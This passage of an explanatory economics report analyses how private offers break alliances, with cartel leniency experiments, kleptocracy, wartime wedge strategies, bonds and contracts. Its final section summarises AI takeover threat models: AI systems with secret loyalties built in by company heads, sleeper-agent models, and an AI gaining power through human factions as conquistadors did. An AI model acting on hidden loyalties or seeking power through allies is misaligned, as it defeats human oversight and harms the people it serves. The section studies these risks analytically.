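| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone, but customers paid about as much as they would have with no law, because the remaining cartels charged more. The figure of 7.0 somewhat exaggerates how much more they charged. With leniency, a cheat usually reported the cartel at once, so the price war that followed didn't count toward the cartel's average price. With fines only, the cartel often still existed during the price war, which lowered its average.

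With fines only, 29% of the participants whose partner had cheated reported the cartel openly, although doing so cost them 200. When the researchers removed the option to report, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6, so the threat of being reported had been keeping prices up. Participants reported openly even when they got a new partner every round and had nothing to gain from a reputation. It seems that some people are angry enough to carry out a punishment that hurts everyone, whereas Ali and Liu's players would abandon it.

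With leniency, 70% of those who undercut the agreed price also reported secretly, which left their partners no chance to report them. But this ruined trust, and participants who cheated after a period of successful collusion earned an average of 119 a round afterwards, compared with 160 when there were only fines. Members therefore had more to lose by cheating, which may explain why the cartels that did form with leniency lasted.

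The reward had the strongest effect, and it cost the authority nothing because the betrayed partner paid for it. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round the cartels formed. Many participants seem to have proposed a cartel just so they could betray the other person. Pairs could have exploited the scheme by taking turns to collect the reward, but none did.

Real firms might be better at this than students who don't know who their partner is. The fine in the experiment was also the same however long a cartel had lasted, whereas most countries impose larger fines on long and profitable cartels.

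### Counting cartels that nobody has found

Experimenters can see every cartel in the laboratory, but most published estimates suggest that authorities uncover only 10% to 33% of cartels outside it, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. A successful leniency programme could raise the number of discoveries by exposing more cartels or lower it by preventing them.

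To see the problem, suppose that 10% of cartels collapse on their own each year.

| | New cartels per year | Chance of discovery per year | Cartels operating | Discoveries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before leniency | 20 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Just after it starts | 20 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Later, if as many cartels form | 20 | 20% | 67 | 13 |
| Later, if half as many form | 10 | 20% | 33 | 7 |
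| Later, if authorities stop looking | 20 | 5% | 133 | 7 |

Discoveries jump when the programme begins and then decline. If they end up at or below their old level while detection stays high, fewer cartels must be forming. But the last two rows have the same number of discoveries, even though the last row has four times as many cartels.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used this reasoning to study twenty years of American cartel prosecutions. Cartel discoveries peaked after the 1993 reform and then fell. Miller concludes that the data are consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. Also in 2009, Steffen Brenner studied the first European leniency programme and found no significant increase in deterrence.

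Cartel duration provides another clue. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang showed that when detection improves, the weakest cartels collapse at once and authorities never find them. Authorities then find only the stronger cartels that remain, so the average duration of discovered cartels rises at first. The average falls later if the policy keeps working.

Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, looked for this pattern in 227 cases from the European Commission and the Spanish authority. Spain introduced leniency in 2008, twelve years after the EU, so each could serve as a comparison for the other, which gives better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. The average duration of discovered cartels roughly doubled in the short run and fell by around 57% in the long run, as the theory predicts. But the researchers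 acknowledge that they can't tell whether leniency has made undetected cartels more stable, as the experiment suggests it may have.

### Why firms stopped applying, and started again

Leniency applications fell by 65% across 51 jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). The pandemic explains only part of this decline, since applications had already fallen by 42% by 2019.

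One explanation is that customers can sue a cartel member for damages even if the authority has waived its fine. Suppose that in the investigation example, any firm whose guilt becomes known also pays 50 in damages. Confessing alone then costs 50, and a firm will keep quiet if it is at least 69% sure the other will too, down from 91% without damages. But this explanation doesn't fully fit the evidence, because applications fell just as sharply in the United States, which has allowed such lawsuits for much longer, according to an article published by PYMNTS.

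Leniency may also have weakened firms' incentive to confess. Lapenta suggests that authorities came to depend on confessions and put less effort into finding cartels themselves, so firms had less to fear from keeping quiet. Lapenta doubts the alternative explanation, that fewer cartels were left to report, because some European and American studies suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected is high and has barely changed, though these studies rest on strong assumptions.

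The decline has since partly reversed. Leniency applications rose from 201 in 2021 to 248 in 2022 and 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, according to the OECD. They then fell by 20% in 2024. Applications to the European Commission, however, rose for the fourth year in a row, according to A&O Shearman's *Global immunity, leniency activity sees little rise in 2024*. According to the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), 11% of enforcement actions in 2025 stemmed from a leniency applicant and 32% from a complaint. The leniency share among cartel cases may be higher, because the report also covers other offences.

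### A ruler who never has to pay

In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier explain how a ruler who exploits several groups can stay in power even though the groups could remove him together. Their ruler robs all the groups, whereas the leader in Weingast's resistance game robs one subject and pays the other.

Suppose two groups each produce 10 a year, and would keep it all if they removed the ruler. One group calls for his removal, and he responds before the other has decided whether to join. He takes everything the challengers produce and gives it to the second group, which also keeps all its own output. The second group gets 20 this year. If the ruler normally leaves each group y a year, the second group refuses to join when

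(1 − δ) × 20 + δy ≥ 10.

The challengers would then get nothing for the year. They can foresee this, so they don't challenge him, and the ruler never has to pay the reward.

The promise is credible because a ruler about to lose power is better off giving up one year's revenue than losing every year's. Dal Bó's vote buyer also relies on promising a large payment that never has to be made, but must convince the voters that the money exists, whereas the ruler can pay immediately.

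The discount factor δ determines how much the ruler can take. The last column adds foreign aid of 10 a year, which he can also give away and which would stop if he fell.

| δ | Least he must leave each group | Least he must leave each group, with aid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Acemoglu and colleagues likewise conclude that this kind of rule is easier when the groups are short-sighted and when the ruler has income from aid or natural resources. Their examples are Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic.

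A theory in which the crucial payment never happens is hard to test. If nobody challenges a ruler, the threat of that payment may be working, or people may be afraid of the army. Mobutu did reward some of his opponents. A court sentenced his former foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, to death for treason in 1977, and Mobutu later made him prime minister. Rewards like this may have made the threat believable, but they also show that Mobutu could not rely on threats alone.

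### Concessions between rival states

The political scientist Timothy Crawford uses the term "wedge strategy" for a state's attempt to break up an opposing alliance or prevent one from forming. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), he argues that these strategies work best when the state makes concessions to one opponent while standing firm against the main one. Threats against both give them a reason to stay together.

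A concession must also be worth more than what the other side can offer. In one of two cases Crawford compares from the years before the Second World War, Britain tried to keep Italy away from Germany, and in 1938 agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia. But Mussolini also wanted territory at France's expense, which a German victory might bring him, and Italy entered the war on Germany's side in 1940.

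Germany had more success with the Soviet Union in August 1939. Britain and France were also negotiating with Moscow, but Germany offered it a free hand in eastern Poland, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Bessarabia through a secret protocol. Britain and France could hardly match this, since they had promised to defend Poland.

In an earlier article, Crawford examined how Britain helped keep Spain out of the war in 1940 and 1941. Spain badly needed imported grain and fuel, and Britain, whose navy controlled the sea routes, let limited supplies through. Britain could withdraw this concession at any time, so it was also a threat. Franco had also asked Hitler for large parts of French North Africa, which Hitler was unwilling to promise, so Spain might have stayed out anyway.

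Pressure alone may sometimes split an alliance. The historian John Lewis Gaddis described how American officials in the 1950s hoped that a hard line against China would make it demand more help than the Soviet Union was willing to give. The two allies did fall out, though they had many other quarrels.

Concessions and threats are difficult to compare because states choose whom to tempt and whom to threaten. Suppose that 60% of wavering allies and 20% of committed ones would leave an alliance whatever a rival did. If rivals make concessions to the wavering allies and threaten the committed ones, concessions will appear three times as effective, even if neither method has any effect. Crawford's detailed histories help because they examine what leaders were weighing at the time, but they cover too few cases to establish how often wedge strategies succeed. Some secret deals may also never be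 discovered. The 1939 protocol became public because the Allies captured German archives, and the Soviet government denied its existence until 1989.

### Tlaxcala and Cortés

When Hernán Cortés reached central Mexico in 1519, Tlaxcala was an independent state almost surrounded by the Aztec empire, which had fought it for decades and cut off its trade in salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about two weeks before making peace and joining them against the Aztecs.

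The Tlaxcalans faced their real choice in the summer of 1520. The Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses, and his surviving men had retreated to Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys came to propose an alliance against the Spaniards. Xicotencatl the Younger, a Tlaxcalan commander, wanted to accept. Maxixcatzin, one of the leading rulers, opposed the alliance, and his side won.

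Tlaxcala was therefore declining to form an alliance rather than deserting one. Historians such as Ross Hassig, in *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest*, attribute the decision to local politics and the Tlaxcalans' long war with the Aztecs. In this report's terms, Tlaxcala's reservation payoff was low because, if it had turned on Cortés, it would have had to trust its oldest enemy once the Spaniards were gone. Texcoco is closer to a defecting member. It was one of the three cities that ruled the empire, and Ixtlilxochitl, who was fighting his relatives for its throne, sided with the Spanish.

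According to Tlaxcalan accounts recorded decades later, Cortés promised Tlaxcala a share of the spoils, freedom from tribute and control of neighbouring towns, including Cholula. Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952) traces what the Tlaxcalans received. The Spanish Crown kept Tlaxcala under its direct authority, so no individual Spaniard could claim its people's labour and tribute, as happened elsewhere. Tlaxcala kept its native government and received a coat of arms. It did not get Cholula, and it had to pay the Crown a yearly tribute in maize. Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged in 1521 for deserting during the campaign.

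It is difficult to know how much Cortés promised. He described the alliance in letters meant to impress his king, and the Tlaxcalans recorded their version while petitioning the Crown for privileges. Both had reason to exaggerate Tlaxcala's loyalty, and the Tlaxcalans also had reason to exaggerate what Spain owed them.

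## Rules and contracts that protect an alliance

In the three-member alliance, each member gets 12 and two signatures break the agreement. A bidder who openly approaches everyone at once pays 24 for a breakup that costs the members 36. The ideal defence would raise the price to 36. Bidders who gain less than the members lose would then stay away, and any who went ahead would have to cover the members' losses.

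### The same offer to everyone

An equal-treatment rule requires the offerer to pay every member the same amount. The offerer needs at least two of the three members to sign, and neither of those two will sign for less than 12, so it must pay 12 to all three. An offerer with a G of 30 would make 6 without the rule but lose 6 with it.

The rule also removes the advantage of approaching members one at a time. If the single price is below 12, member 3 will refuse even after another member has signed. Members 1 and 2 can foresee this, so neither has to fear that the alliance will fail without them.

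The rule costs the members nothing while no one is making offers. But an offerer can get around it by promising 12 each to the first two members who sign. That offer is open to everyone and again costs 24. The rule also does little to prevent panic. Three equal offers of almost nothing satisfy it, and all three members may sign if each expects the others to. In the Copenhagen experiment, too, equal offers often kept the rival out.

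Equal payments also protect members poorly if some have much more to lose than others. Chen and Zápal (2022), in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, extend the exclusive-contract model to customers of different sizes. In an example that fits their model, a seller has two small customers, who would each gain 8 from a rival's entry, and a large one, who would gain 24. Keeping the rival out earns the seller 6 from each small customer and 18 from the large one, and requires only the two small customers' signatures. The seller offers everyone 8. The small customers sign because this covers their loss, and the large one signs because the rival will stay out anyway. The seller pays 24 and earns 30, while the large customer is 16 worse off. A rule requiring equal payments per unit bought would have raised the seller's cost to 40 and prevented the deal.

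### A deposit that defectors lose

Members can also post bonds, which are deposits they lose if they sign with the offerer. Suppose each member leaves 5 with a third party, and an offerer with a G of 20 approaches the members in turn. Without the bonds, this would have cost the offerer 12.

1. If one member has signed when the offerer reaches member 3, member 3 can get 12 by refusing. Signing would cost it the bond, so it demands 17. The offerer would pay this, because 17 is less than 20.
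2. If member 1 has signed, member 2 knows that the offerer can still buy member 3. Refusing would save member 2's bond but not the alliance, so member 2 signs for 5.
3. If member 1 has refused, the offerer needs both of the others at 17 each. That comes to 34, so it gives up.
4. Member 1 can therefore count on 12 by refusing, and demands 17.

The offerer would have to pay 17 + 5 = 22 to gain 20, so it makes no offer. In general, a bond of b protects this alliance against any G up to 12 + 2b. A bond of 9 protects it when G is 30, and a bond of 12 raises the price to the full 36.

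Bonds also work against schemes that cost the offerer almost nothing, because a member who signs loses the bond whatever the others do. In Dal Bó's committee of five, an offerer could buy the decision for 0.4, but the same scheme would cost 20.4 if each member lost a bond of 5 by voting yes.

Members who post a bond get the money back if they stay loyal, but they can't use it in the meantime, and they may lose it if someone wrongly concludes that they defected. Poorer members may be unable to afford a large enough bond.

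It also matters who gets the forfeited money. If it goes to a third party, that party would collect 10 from the two defectors and could pass it on to the offerer, bringing the offerer's net cost back down to 12. Giving the money to the loyal members avoids this, but then they gain by accusing one another.

### How large the penalty must be

A bond large enough to cover a single loss may be far too small if one defection does lasting damage. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, study this problem in committees that hold decryption keys for a blockchain. Users encrypt their transactions so that nobody can profit by trading ahead of them. Any large enough group of members can decrypt the transactions early and could sell that ability to a trader. If the key stays in use, the buyer can keep reading transactions long after the sale.

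The researchers assume that members of the group can divide the proceeds freely, so the group acts like a single player. What matters is then the total penalty, since the members can compensate whoever bears most of it. Let v_r be what the group can earn from access to period r. A group S that sells in period t must face a penalty κ(S) of at least

κ(S) ≥ Σ δ^(r − t) v_r (over all periods r that the sale opens up).

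This must hold for every t, because the group will sell at the most profitable time. In the example, access is worth $50,000 a period and δ is 0.95.

| Periods that one sale opens up | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $185,494 |
| All later periods | $1,000,000 |

If investigators catch the group only 40% of the time, the expected cost of a $500,000 fine is $200,000. This is enough in the first two cases but only a fifth of the amount needed in the third.

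The deposit required from each member equals the highest earnings per member that any group can achieve. If any seven of ten members can decrypt, and a sale earns $1,000,000 whoever takes part, each member must deposit about $143,000. If all ten together could earn $2,000,000, each would have to deposit $200,000, so a larger group can be harder to deter than the smallest one.

A penalty based on the typical case may also be too low. The researchers use data on 196,691 attacks in which traders on the Ethereum blockchain placed orders around someone else's. The median profit was $24, but the largest was $20,084. For a key that lasts 32 blocks, the penalty would be $770 if based on the median profit and about $643,000 if based on the largest.

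Lin and colleagues recommend changing the keys often, so that one sale reveals less. This works in their model because a sale becomes public and the sellers lose their places on the committee. If nobody can identify the sellers, they receive the new keys too and can sell again.

The same reasoning applies to the three-member alliance. If a breakup is permanent and all the amounts recur every year, a δ of 0.9 makes them worth ten times as much, so the bond must rise from 5 to 50. Instead of raising the bond, the members could agree that a defection suspends the agreement for only one year.

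### Higher thresholds and vetoes

An alliance that can survive more defections is harder to buy. The three-member alliance would cost 36 to break if all three members had to sign. If one signature were enough, an offerer with a G of 20 could break it for almost nothing, because members 1 and 2 would know that the offerer could still buy member 3 for 12.

A higher threshold may require spare capacity, such as extra votes in a voting bloc, and members must share the benefits with whoever supplies it. A unanimity rule also lets any member block a change that would benefit everyone, or demand payment for agreeing to it.

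Sometimes only certain members have a veto. In Chen and Zápal's model, a veto customer is large enough to support the rival alone, so the seller can't keep the rival out without that customer's signature. A veto customer signs only if fully compensated, which protects that customer but may not protect the others.

For example, suppose a large customer with a veto would gain 16 from a rival's entry, and a small customer would gain 8. Without competition, the seller earns 12 from the large customer and 6 from the small one. The seller first asks the small customer to sign for no payment. If the small customer refuses, the seller can pay the large one 16 to sign and earn 18 from both, so the rival will stay out anyway. The small customer therefore signs. The seller then stops, because getting the large customer to sign would cost 16 and bring in only 12 more. The rival enters and serves the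 large customer, while the small one is tied to the seller and misses out on the gain of 8.

If the seller had approached both customers at once, it would have paid the large one 16, kept the rival out and made a profit of 2. Approaching them in turn earns it 6 and lets the rival in. But when the customers are identical, approaching them in turn never helps a rival. Authorities that check only whether a rival has entered the market would miss the small customer's loss.

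Chen and Zápal also find cases where the seller deliberately makes an offer the customer will refuse, because the refusal weakens the next customer's position. A refusal therefore doesn't always mean the defence is working.

### Disclosure, extra pay and counter-offers

Disclosing side payments helps a lasting alliance because the members can respond to the terms of a deal. In a single round, though, disclosure can help someone who makes offers to the members one at a time, because member 2 will sign for a small payment once it sees that member 1 has signed.

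An alliance could therefore keep all decisions sealed until every member has decided, and publish the terms afterwards. But the offerer will want to show member 2 member 1's signed contract. As with a secret ballot, the rule works only if member 1 cannot prove what it decided.

Another defence is to pay a pivotal member more, but this can backfire. Suppose member 1 receives 20 of the alliance's 36, and the others get 8 each. An offerer with a G of 20 can't profit by buying member 1 for 20. But if member 1 refuses a lower offer, the offerer can now buy both of the others for 16, leaving member 1 with nothing. Member 1 therefore signs for almost nothing, and so does member 2. The extra pay reduces the price from 12 to almost zero.

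No fixed division of the 36 can stop this offerer. Members 2 and 3 would need 20 between them to make member 1's refusal effective, which leaves at most 16 for member 1. The alliance needs payments that reward refusal itself and that members owe even if the alliance later fails. Members 2 and 3 could then protect the original equal division by promising to pay member 1 for refusing. Signing wouldn't cancel this debt, so each would still demand 12 from the offerer, and the offerer would give up.

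A fund for counter-offers works in a similar way. Suppose the offerer makes all its offers at once, and the alliance can then spend up to 6 to win members back. If the offerer buys two members, the alliance needs to win back only one, so each must get 12 + 6 = 18. If the offerer buys all three, the alliance must win back two and can spend only 3 on each, so each must get 15. The cheapest plan, buying two members, now costs the offerer 36 instead of 24. If the fund deters the offer, the alliance spends nothing.

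The alliance must be able to respond last, because an outsider that can return after the alliance has spent its fund for counter-offers will pay only what it would have paid without the fund. Members may also invent outside offers to collect a counter-offer, so the alliance needs some proof that an offer is real.

### The case against banning private deals

A complete ban on private deals would block some beneficial ones. If G is 50, a breakup leaves the offerer and the members better off by a total of 14, but a ban would prevent it even if the offerer were willing to compensate everyone. A ban would also stop members 2 and 3 from paying member 1 to stay. In the tuna alliance, tolerating some side deals may have kept members from leaving.

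There is also a more general argument for allowing private deals. *Contractual Chains* (Watson, 2024) examines groups whose members can make contracts only in pairs and can't see one another's contracts. A contract between two members can make a payment depend on what a third member does, but not on what contracts the third member has signed. Watson proves that some procedure for making such contracts lets the group reach the outcome with the highest total payoff.

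In his main example, firms 2 and 3 want to work together on a project. Each needs a special part from its own supplier, and neither supplier can contract with the other supplier or the other firm.

| | Supplier 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Supplier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both suppliers make the part | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Neither makes it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Only supplier 4 makes it, and supplier 1 takes advantage | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

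Watson's 2021 draft gives contracts that solve the problem. Each firm pays its supplier 3 for the part, and the supplier owes a penalty of 8 if it fails to make it. Firms 2 and 3 each promise to pay 4 to the other if their own supplier fails. Each firm also promises its supplier an extra 4 if the other firm's supplier fails. If everyone cooperates, the suppliers get 5 each and the firms get 3 each, so all four do better than if neither supplier made the part.

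Supplier 1 might try to get 9 by refusing to sign while supplier 4 makes the part. The contracts prevent this by setting off a chain of cancellations:

1. Firm 2 expects to owe firm 3 a penalty, so it cancels their contract while cancelling is still free.
2. Firm 3 infers that supplier 1 has dropped out. It would owe supplier 4 a total of 7, so it pays a fee of 6 to cancel.
3. Supplier 4 no longer makes the part, and supplier 1 gets 4 instead of the 5 it would have earned by signing.

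The draft proved that a group could get as close as it liked to the best total, and the published version proves that it can reach it. Both results require that contracts link everyone directly or through others, that courts can verify everyone's actions, and that pairs can respond to what happens in their other relationships. Cancellation must also be possible but not free at the last moment. Watson's 2024 supplement to *Contractual Chains* shows how the result can fail:

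- **A missing link.** If firms 2 and 3 cannot contract with each other, each supplier and its firm do better together by not making the part.
- **Fixed deadlines.** If each pair must commit by a set date, a supplier whose date comes no earlier than the other's can refuse at the last moment. The other supplier cannot react. In this example, the best outcome then occurs with a probability of at most 6/7.
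- **Too little time.** A group of n members may need n − 1 rounds of messages, so that a refusal at one end can affect decisions at the other.
- **Actions that courts can't fully verify.** A manager gains 5 from each of two workers who makes an effort, which costs the worker 3. A court can tell only whether both have worked. If the manager promises each a bonus of 4 when both work, the manager earns 10 − 8 = 2. But by secretly refusing to contract with one worker, the manager gets 5 from the other and owes no bonus. Watson proves that no procedure can get both to work.

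Even when the conditions hold, other equilibria with lower totals may exist. Watson presents the theorem as a benchmark, not a prediction that real groups will succeed. The theorem applies to an alliance facing an outsider only if the outsider is also part of the chain. The outsider's gain then counts in the total, so the best outcome keeps the three-member alliance together when G is 30 but not when G is 50.

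Contracts that take effect together may be easier to use. In *Smart Contracting in Network Markets* (Duffie and Wang, 2026), each firm can approve the terms proposed to it, and the contracts become binding only if all the other firms approve theirs. The firms then agree at once on the best outcome in every equilibrium of a standard type, in which their choices don't depend on irrelevant history. In the 2025 version, which covered tree-shaped networks, including chains and hubs, every firm gains equally.

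An alliance could use the same idea by requiring all three members to approve before any separate deal takes effect. The offerer would have to pay 36, as under equal treatment, but could offer different terms to members with different losses. In a large alliance, a single missing reply could block a good deal.

### When members' own promises do the damage

Jackson and Wilkie make the main opposing argument. In their model, players can also make payments depend on one another's actions, and courts enforce every promise. The players may still fail to reach the best outcome, because each uses promises to get a larger share.

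In one contribution game, each player gets 2 if both contribute, but a player who withholds while the other contributes gets 4. An obvious solution is for each to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. Neither then gains by withholding while the other contributes, and if both contribute, the payments cancel out.

But the row player can do better by promising slightly more than 1 for each contribution, whoever makes it, while the column player's promise of 2 stands. The column player now prefers to contribute even if the row player withholds. The row player withholds, pays slightly more than 1 and keeps almost 3. The column player gets almost nothing, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

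Either player could secure almost 3 in this way, so an agreement would have to give them about 6 in total. Their combined payoff is at most 4, so no pair of definite promises can support contributions by both. Promises of matching funds look more successful in earlier economic models because those models let people reward only certain kinds of action.

The two results differ because the rules for making promises differ. Jackson and Wilkie's players announce one-sided promises at the same time and cannot respond before choosing what to do. In Watson's procedure, both parties must consent to a contract, and they can cancel it when another deal falls through. The order of promises matters even with two players. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that taking turns to make binding offers preserves some efficient outcomes that simultaneous promises destroy.

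Who can pay whom also matters. In *The Formation of Networks with Side Payments*, Bloch and Jackson (2004) find that in many settings only inefficient networks form if players can make payments only on their own links. Efficient networks can form under this restriction if new links never benefit outsiders and the gains from links meet a further mathematical condition.

Jackson and Wilkie report that larger groups fare better than the two-player groups in their most damaging examples. Where promises fail, they expect people to develop other institutions, such as limits on which side contracts are allowed, agents who hold bonds, and binding decisions by a third party.

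## AI systems and deals with one faction

Bonds, courts and lasting relationships protect an alliance only if the person making a private offer can't ignore them, and advanced AI might create offerers that can. It might also give humans a reason to make private offers to some AI systems, since several systems acting together could be more dangerous than any one of them.

AI systems could be involved in deals with one faction in two separate ways. An AI system, or the people who control it, could offer benefits to one group of humans and so break up a wider agreement to restrain AI. Humans could also offer a deal to one AI system so that it won't join others against them. Writing on both consists mostly of models, scenarios and historical comparisons, with little direct evidence.

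### Groups that AI harms first

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between two movements. One wants to limit AI to uses that assist human workers. The other, which includes AI companies and their backers, wants no such limits. The first movement contains both current victims, such as artists and writers already losing work to AI, and future victims. Park and Tegmark, who openly side with the first movement, ask why the future victims do so little to help.

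In the model, the restraining movement has m separate parts and its opponents have n. The two sides fight a series of battles, one part against another. The restrainers win the conflict once their victories outnumber their defeats by n, and lose it once their defeats outnumber their victories by m. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts. If the opponents are s times as strong in total, the restrainers win any given battle with probability

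p = 1/(1 + sm/n).

Splitting up makes each part weaker, but it also gives the opponents more parts to defeat. When the opponents have two parts, the restrainers' chances of winning the whole conflict are:

| Parts in the restraining movement | Opponents half as strong | Opponents twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 76% | 11% |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best for a movement facing sufficiently strong opponents, and they assume that the backers of AI are that strong. Against weak opponents, a movement of two parts does slightly better than a united one.

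Unity has a price, however. Each member pays c now to support it, and gets a benefit of b in every later year if the movement wins. Write q for the chance of winning. With a discount factor of δ, a member supports unity if

[q(united) − q(divided)] × b × δ/(1 − δ) > c.

If the opponents are twice as strong, uniting two parts raises the chance of winning from 20% to 33%. A member with a δ of 0.9 would pay up to 1.2b for this, compared with only 0.13b for a member with a δ of 0.5.

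Park and Tegmark derive five reasons why members might not join. Myopic members care little about later years. Naive members underestimate b because they don't see how much they stand to lose. Defeatist members think the opponents are so strong that unity would hardly matter. A member with a δ of 0.9 who believed that s was 20 instead of 2 would give up at most 0.06b to join. Complacent members underestimate the opponents, and one who believed that s was 0.5 would see no point in uniting. Collaborationist members expect to be better off if the other side wins, so b is negative for them and they would refuse to join even if they had to give up nothing.

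The model has no side payments, but one is easy to add. Park and Tegmark assume that unity requires every member's consent, which makes every member pivotal. Suppose there are 20 members, δ is 0.9 and each member gives up b by joining. Each member's net gain from unity is then 1.2b − b = 0.2b. An offerer can prevent unity by paying one member slightly more than 0.2b, and the movement as a whole loses 4b. Real movements rarely need everyone's consent, so paying one member may achieve much less. But the model also leaves out the reason each member has to let others bear the burden when a movement can manage without some of its members.

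### How far the history supports the model

Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence "preliminary corroboration". In one example, packaging companies created the anti-litter group Keep America Beautiful, which presented waste as a matter of personal behaviour. In another, plastics companies set up a council to promote recycling, although less than 10% of plastic gets recycled. Park and Tegmark argue that both campaigns separated environmentalists who wanted to clean up waste immediately from those who wanted companies to produce less of it. The companies changed what people thought was worth doing, but neither campaign involved a private offer.

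The military examples are further from the model's central question. In North Africa during the Second World War, 36,000 British troops defeated an Italian force of 150,000, whose positions were too far apart to support one another. None of the Italian units had decided to wait and see. In the First Balkan War, a single empire lost to a league of four states because it split its armies. These cases show that scattered forces are vulnerable, but they don't explain why members of an alliance withhold support. The divided side lost in all of the military and corporate examples, so they also can't show how often division leads to defeat.

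The evidence about AI is mixed. In 2022, many digital artists thought the threat from image generators was exaggerated, but within a year the generators had improved greatly. Hollywood's writers and actors acted sooner, going on strike in 2023 with limits on AI among their demands, and the writers won some protection after 146 days. This fits the prediction that groups do better when they act early and together, though one successful strike could have many causes.

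Park and Tegmark also quote technology executives whose remarks might encourage the five attitudes, such as claims that AI is inevitable or that it is too early to worry about it. They acknowledge that the remarks don't prove the executives intended to divide anyone.

### When a leader needs fewer people

A member's refusal matters only if the offerer needs that member. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators still depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do all these jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power with very few human supporters.

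The three-member alliance shows how the price changes. Suppose a leader wants to stage a coup that would be worth 20 to the leader but leave each of three commanders 12 worse off. At first, the leader needs two commanders to take part. Then AI-controlled forces replace some of the troops.

| Commanders the leader still needs | Price if the leader approaches all at once | Price if the leader approaches them in turn |
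|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24, so no coup | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | Almost nothing |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

The commanders lose most of their bargaining power well before the leader can do without them. When the leader needs only one commander, an early refusal achieves nothing, because the leader can buy another. The same applies to the rest of society. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might fail if AI systems could do the strikers' work.

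Forethought describes two more dangers. AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public but obeying one person when it matters. The heads of an AI company could instruct one generation of systems to build such a loyalty into the next, and eventually into military systems. The leaders of a company or government might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons, break into other systems or plan a coup. Secret loyalties are especially hard for an alliance to deal with, because its members may go on believing the leader needs them.

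A leader's human supporters might not benefit for long. Forethought points out that a new ruler could replace even close allies with AI systems after the coup. A ruler who depends on supporters has to keep rewarding them, but one who can easily replace them does not. Supporters who foresee this should demand their reward in advance. AI would therefore make it harder for a leader to win support with promises of later rewards, but this protects the alliance only while the leader still needs people.

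Forethought's recommendations would increase the number of parties who can stop a coup. Governments could buy military AI from several independent providers and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to take power. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, so that a leader whose soldiers refuse illegal orders might not be able to use AI instead. Outside experts could check the systems for secret loyalties.

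This argument concerns AI systems that could outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attacks. Forethought said in April 2025 that AI was still far from this level. It offers some evidence for particular steps in the argument. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their aims until they can act on them, and past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But whether human refusal will lose its value depends on how much of the work AI takes over and whom it obeys.

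### The conquistadors as a precedent

An AI system that starts with few resources might also gain power by making allies. Kokotajlo (2020) argues that this is possible in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, using three conquests from the early 1500s as evidence. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

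Kokotajlo attributes the success of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso to technology and diplomatic and strategic skill that were somewhat better than their opponents'. He thinks the skill came from experience of earlier conquests. All three won over local factions. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had around 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a conflict between two groups of humans, in which the group with AI advisers wins and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

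Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease explains much more of the Europeans' success. Smallpox had killed a large part of the Inca population, including the emperor, before Pizarro arrived, and Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where they had no such advantage, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even an empire that had lost 90% of its people would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. Barnett doubted that a society could function at all after such a loss, so its strength might fall by much more than 90%. He also thought capturing ports was less remarkable than conquering an empire.

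Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests may need a time of chaos and disruption. He withdrew it after reading three long histories, but said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed. He also stressed that he isn't a historian and that a few cases can't prove anything about AI.

Cortés and Pizarro both relied on local allies, so the argument over disease hardly affects the point about separate deals. The cases don't show how much an AI system would resemble a conquistador. Humans today build AI systems, test them and control their supplies, and the Aztecs and Incas did none of this with the invaders. But an AI might understand the people it was dealing with far better than Cortés did.

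The conquerors also fought each other. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo concludes that rivalry between AI systems might not save humans. When a second party makes offers, members of an alliance can often demand more, but they may also have less time to decide. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests that each AI faction would have to weigh the benefits of growing stronger against the risk that a rival would strike first. A faction that could count on human allies might therefore act sooner.

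### Can the winner break its word?

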